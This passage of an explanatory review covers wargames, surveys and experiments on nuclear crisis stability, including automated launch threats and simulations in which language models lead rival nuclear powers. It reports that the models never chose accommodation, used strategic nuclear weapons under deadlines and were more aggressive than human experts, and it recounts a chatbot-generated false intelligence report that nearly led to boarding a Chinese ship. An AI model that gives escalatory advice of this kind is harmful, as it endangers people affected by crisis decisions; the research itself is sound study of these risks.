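In the second scenario, just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans, even though their briefing had told them that they had no access to the neighbour's command network. They were relying on their own optimistic beliefs about what cyberattacks can do.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in an exploit is more dangerous than fear of a vulnerability. "Overconfidence" may be too strong a word for the teams that had an exploit, because their briefing said it would probably work. Better evidence of overconfidence comes from the teams that invented an exploit they did not have, and from players' tendency to play down a vulnerability described in nearly the same words as the exploit.

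Two governments that reasoned like this could read the same technical assessment and each conclude that it had the advantage. In the bargaining model, this disagreement can eliminate the bargaining range. It looks more like a difference in priors than private information, since the teams had no secret evidence to justify their confidence.

Players' confidence in the exploit extended to other kinds of attack. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about disabling the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to use the exploit alone, 19 planned to combine it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four planned to attack without it. The players also saw the exploit as a temporary opening for a conventional campaign, whereas an exchange model would treat it only as a higher chance that no weapons survive to retaliate.

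The game has no opponent, so it cannot test the core of Schelling's account, in which fear passes back and forth between two sides. Most players were not specialists. About 15 percent described themselves as cyber experts and 16 percent as nuclear experts, and 71 percent were American. The exploit was also deliberately extreme. Schneider and colleagues say such a weapon is unlikely to exist unless a state has built a very centralised command network with few backups. The game gives a reason not to build such a network, and Schneider (2026) has since argued that highly centralised networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

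Real leaders might be more cautious than the players because they would be risking real cities, but they might also face pressures that three hours in a classroom cannot reproduce. Even so, the players were strongly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. One team overruled and "impeached" its head of government for wanting to use them.

### Not knowing how good the rival's AI is

A smaller set of games dealt directly with AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a crisis in which two nuclear-armed states quarrel over a third state. The rival's moves were scripted, so it escalated in every round whatever the players did. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far the rival had built AI into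 its armed forces and government. The other knew that the rival had such systems but not how it used them.

The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In the opening round, both groups mixed diplomacy with economic and military measures. Players who knew about the rival's AI chose the mildest signals ten times, compared with four times for players who did not know. The latter preferred medium-strength moves that would test how the rival reacted.

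The groups differed significantly in the last round, after the rival had struck bases, satellites and early-warning radars. The informed group answered with limited strikes and tried to leave the rival a way out. The uninformed group chose a more aggressive conventional response, which its members called "escalating to de-escalate". It also preferred to hit the rival's weapons, while the informed group was more inclined to disrupt the rival's decision-making.

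These results give some support to Kreps's argument that ambiguity about AI is dangerous, but only once the fighting has started. They seem to conflict with those of Schneider and colleagues, whose players became more careful when they were unsure about a vulnerability, but those players doubted their own weapons rather than a rival's AI. A government that doubts its own weapons will fire has a reason to hold back, whereas one that is unsure about a rival's AI can still use its weapons as before.

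CSIS presents the lack of a difference in the early rounds as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because both groups faced a rival that used AI and differed only in what they knew about it. With about 15 players in each group, the test could also have detected only a very large effect. CSIS recommends larger samples, more players from outside the United States, and further versions in which the rival has no AI or better AI.

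Both states in the scenario also had second-strike capability, so the games leave out the belief that AI has made a disarming strike possible, which is the most dangerous belief in the crisis models.

### Threats that carry themselves out

Brinkmanship relies on threats that are partly outside the threatening state's control. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports a survey experiment that tested such a threat on British members of parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons against NATO countries that come to its aid. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

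A deliberate nuclear threat against a nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would provoke devastating retaliation. Suppose a country would lose 10 units by backing down and 1,000 in a nuclear attack. It should resist if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 1 percent. It might put the chance at half a percent if a human leader has to give the order, and at 2 percent if a machine will launch automatically. In that case, it would back down only if the threat were automated.

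The Soviet system known as Dead Hand, or Perimeter, is a partial precedent. It monitored for signs of a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the country's leaders, passed launch authority to a lower-level officer. It was meant to guarantee retaliation, not to win concessions, but Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state could use a similar system to protect its conquests.

Some vulnerable teams in Schneider and colleagues' wargame announced "dead hand" orders to discourage an attack on their command networks. The survey suggests that such an announcement might impress a rival. If so, a government that fears losing its second-strike capability would be more tempted to automate, and a malfunction would then be more dangerous.

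Respondents read that the threat was automated and had no reason to doubt it. A real government would have to decide whether Russia had built the system, whether it worked, and whether anyone could still switch it off. Russia would find this hard to prove, for the same reasons as with other secret military systems. The experiment also measured only the first reaction to a threat. A target that thought the machine might fire even after a concession would have less reason to concede, as in the earlier game where conceding no longer ended the danger.

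### Language models as national leaders

Kenneth Payne of King's College London replaced the human players with three language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear superpowers through 21 games and 329 turns. One superpower had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself.

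On every turn, each model assessed the situation and then predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, as in the crisis games described earlier. Occasionally the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

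The models could concede, but none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. At most, they reduced the level of violence. In Powell's account of crisis stability, a first-strike advantage need not lead to an attack because a frightened state can give way instead, but this only helps if the players are willing to give way.

In Payne's games, threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts accelerated when both sides' threats were highly credible. But in Schwartz and Horowitz's survey, credible threats made people more willing to back down. The difference may come partly from the rules of Payne's games, which always produced a winner. Most games ended in a knockout, and the final balance between the two sides decided the rest. A player who expects a winner to be declared has less reason to value a stalemate than a government that has to live with the result.

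Deadlines changed the language models' behaviour. Payne's percentages imply that Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of the six with deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines. One model that had seemed passive in the open-ended scenarios became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to run out of time and lose. A state in the preventive-war models faces a similar choice if waiting will leave it weaker. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were so few games.

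Payne also found that the models showed little of the reluctance to use nuclear weapons that Schneider and colleagues saw in people, although they rarely launched all-out nuclear attacks. He had no human players for comparison, but he cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

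A commentary in War on the Rocks praises the multi-turn design as an improvement on tests that ask a model for a single decision, and notes that Payne described his findings more cautiously than most headlines did. The simulation is more informative about what a language model might advise than about what a president would do. The three companies have since released stronger models, which may give different advice. But Payne found strong parallels with the strategic styles of an earlier generation of models in a simpler game, so some tendencies may persist across generations.

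### What moves a model towards war

Long simulations make it hard to see which facts affect a model's decisions. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) used a simpler method. It gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of a possible war and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 whether it would order an invasion. Seven facts could each take one of two values, such as a high or low chance of victory. Combining them in every way across five scenarios gave 640 descriptions, and the model answered each one 100 times.

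The average score was 35. High domestic support added about 26 points and a high chance of victory added about 23, so the regression estimate of the average was roughly 11 when both were low and 59 when both were high. Military deaths, civilian deaths, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered the score, generally by five to ten points. These reductions were larger when support and the chance of victory were high.

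The direction of these effects agrees with the bargaining model, in which a state's demands rise with its chance of winning and fall with the cost of war. But participants couldn't make offers, so the experiment doesn't test whether a settlement would have prevented the war. Domestic support also had a strong effect, which most of the models leave out because they treat each state as a single player.

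Chupilkin found much less support for the logic of preventive war. A closing window of opportunity had a significant effect in only two of the five scenarios. He calls one of these "preemptive war", but it involves a country that may be rebuilding banned weapons, so it is preventive by the definitions used here. The result is hard to compare with the effect of deadlines in Payne's games. A deadline there could decide who won, whereas the closing window in Chupilkin's vignettes was a few words in a list of considerations. The vignettes also omitted how much stronger the enemy would become, which matters most in the models of preventive attack.

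Larger models differed enough to discourage generalising. GPT-4o gave an average score of 2, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave 39. Both gave more weight to the closing window than GPT-4o mini did. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was also less willing to invade when victory was more likely, which no model of rational war would predict. All of these systems are now old, and answering a paragraph with a number is very different from deciding to go to war.

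### A false report about a Chinese ship

A recent incident shows how AI can distort beliefs outside a laboratory. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the American military in the spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.

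Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises what CNN's four anonymous sources said. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation.

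CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source said that the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. That claim is overstated, because boarding a cargo ship is many steps away from a nuclear exchange and nothing in the published accounts suggests that either government feared a first strike.

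The incident still matters for the models because most of them assume that a government knows how reliable its information is. In the earlier inspection example, a positive report from a source that was right 80 percent of the time raised suspicion from 10 percent to only 31 percent, too low to justify an attack. If officials wrongly believe the source is right 99 percent of the time, the same report raises their suspicion to 92 percent. According to Schuler, the familiar format apparently made the chatbot's answer look like conventional intelligence. He also cites CNN's finding that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking AI-generated information.

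China might have known that the cargo was harmless and seen the boarding as an unprovoked attack, while American officials thought they were stopping a nuclear shipment. Comparing evidence would probably have settled that disagreement, because it came from a factual mistake rather than different priors. The officials who caught the mistake had time to look again before anyone boarded, but a government that believed its missiles were about to be destroyed might have only minutes to do so.
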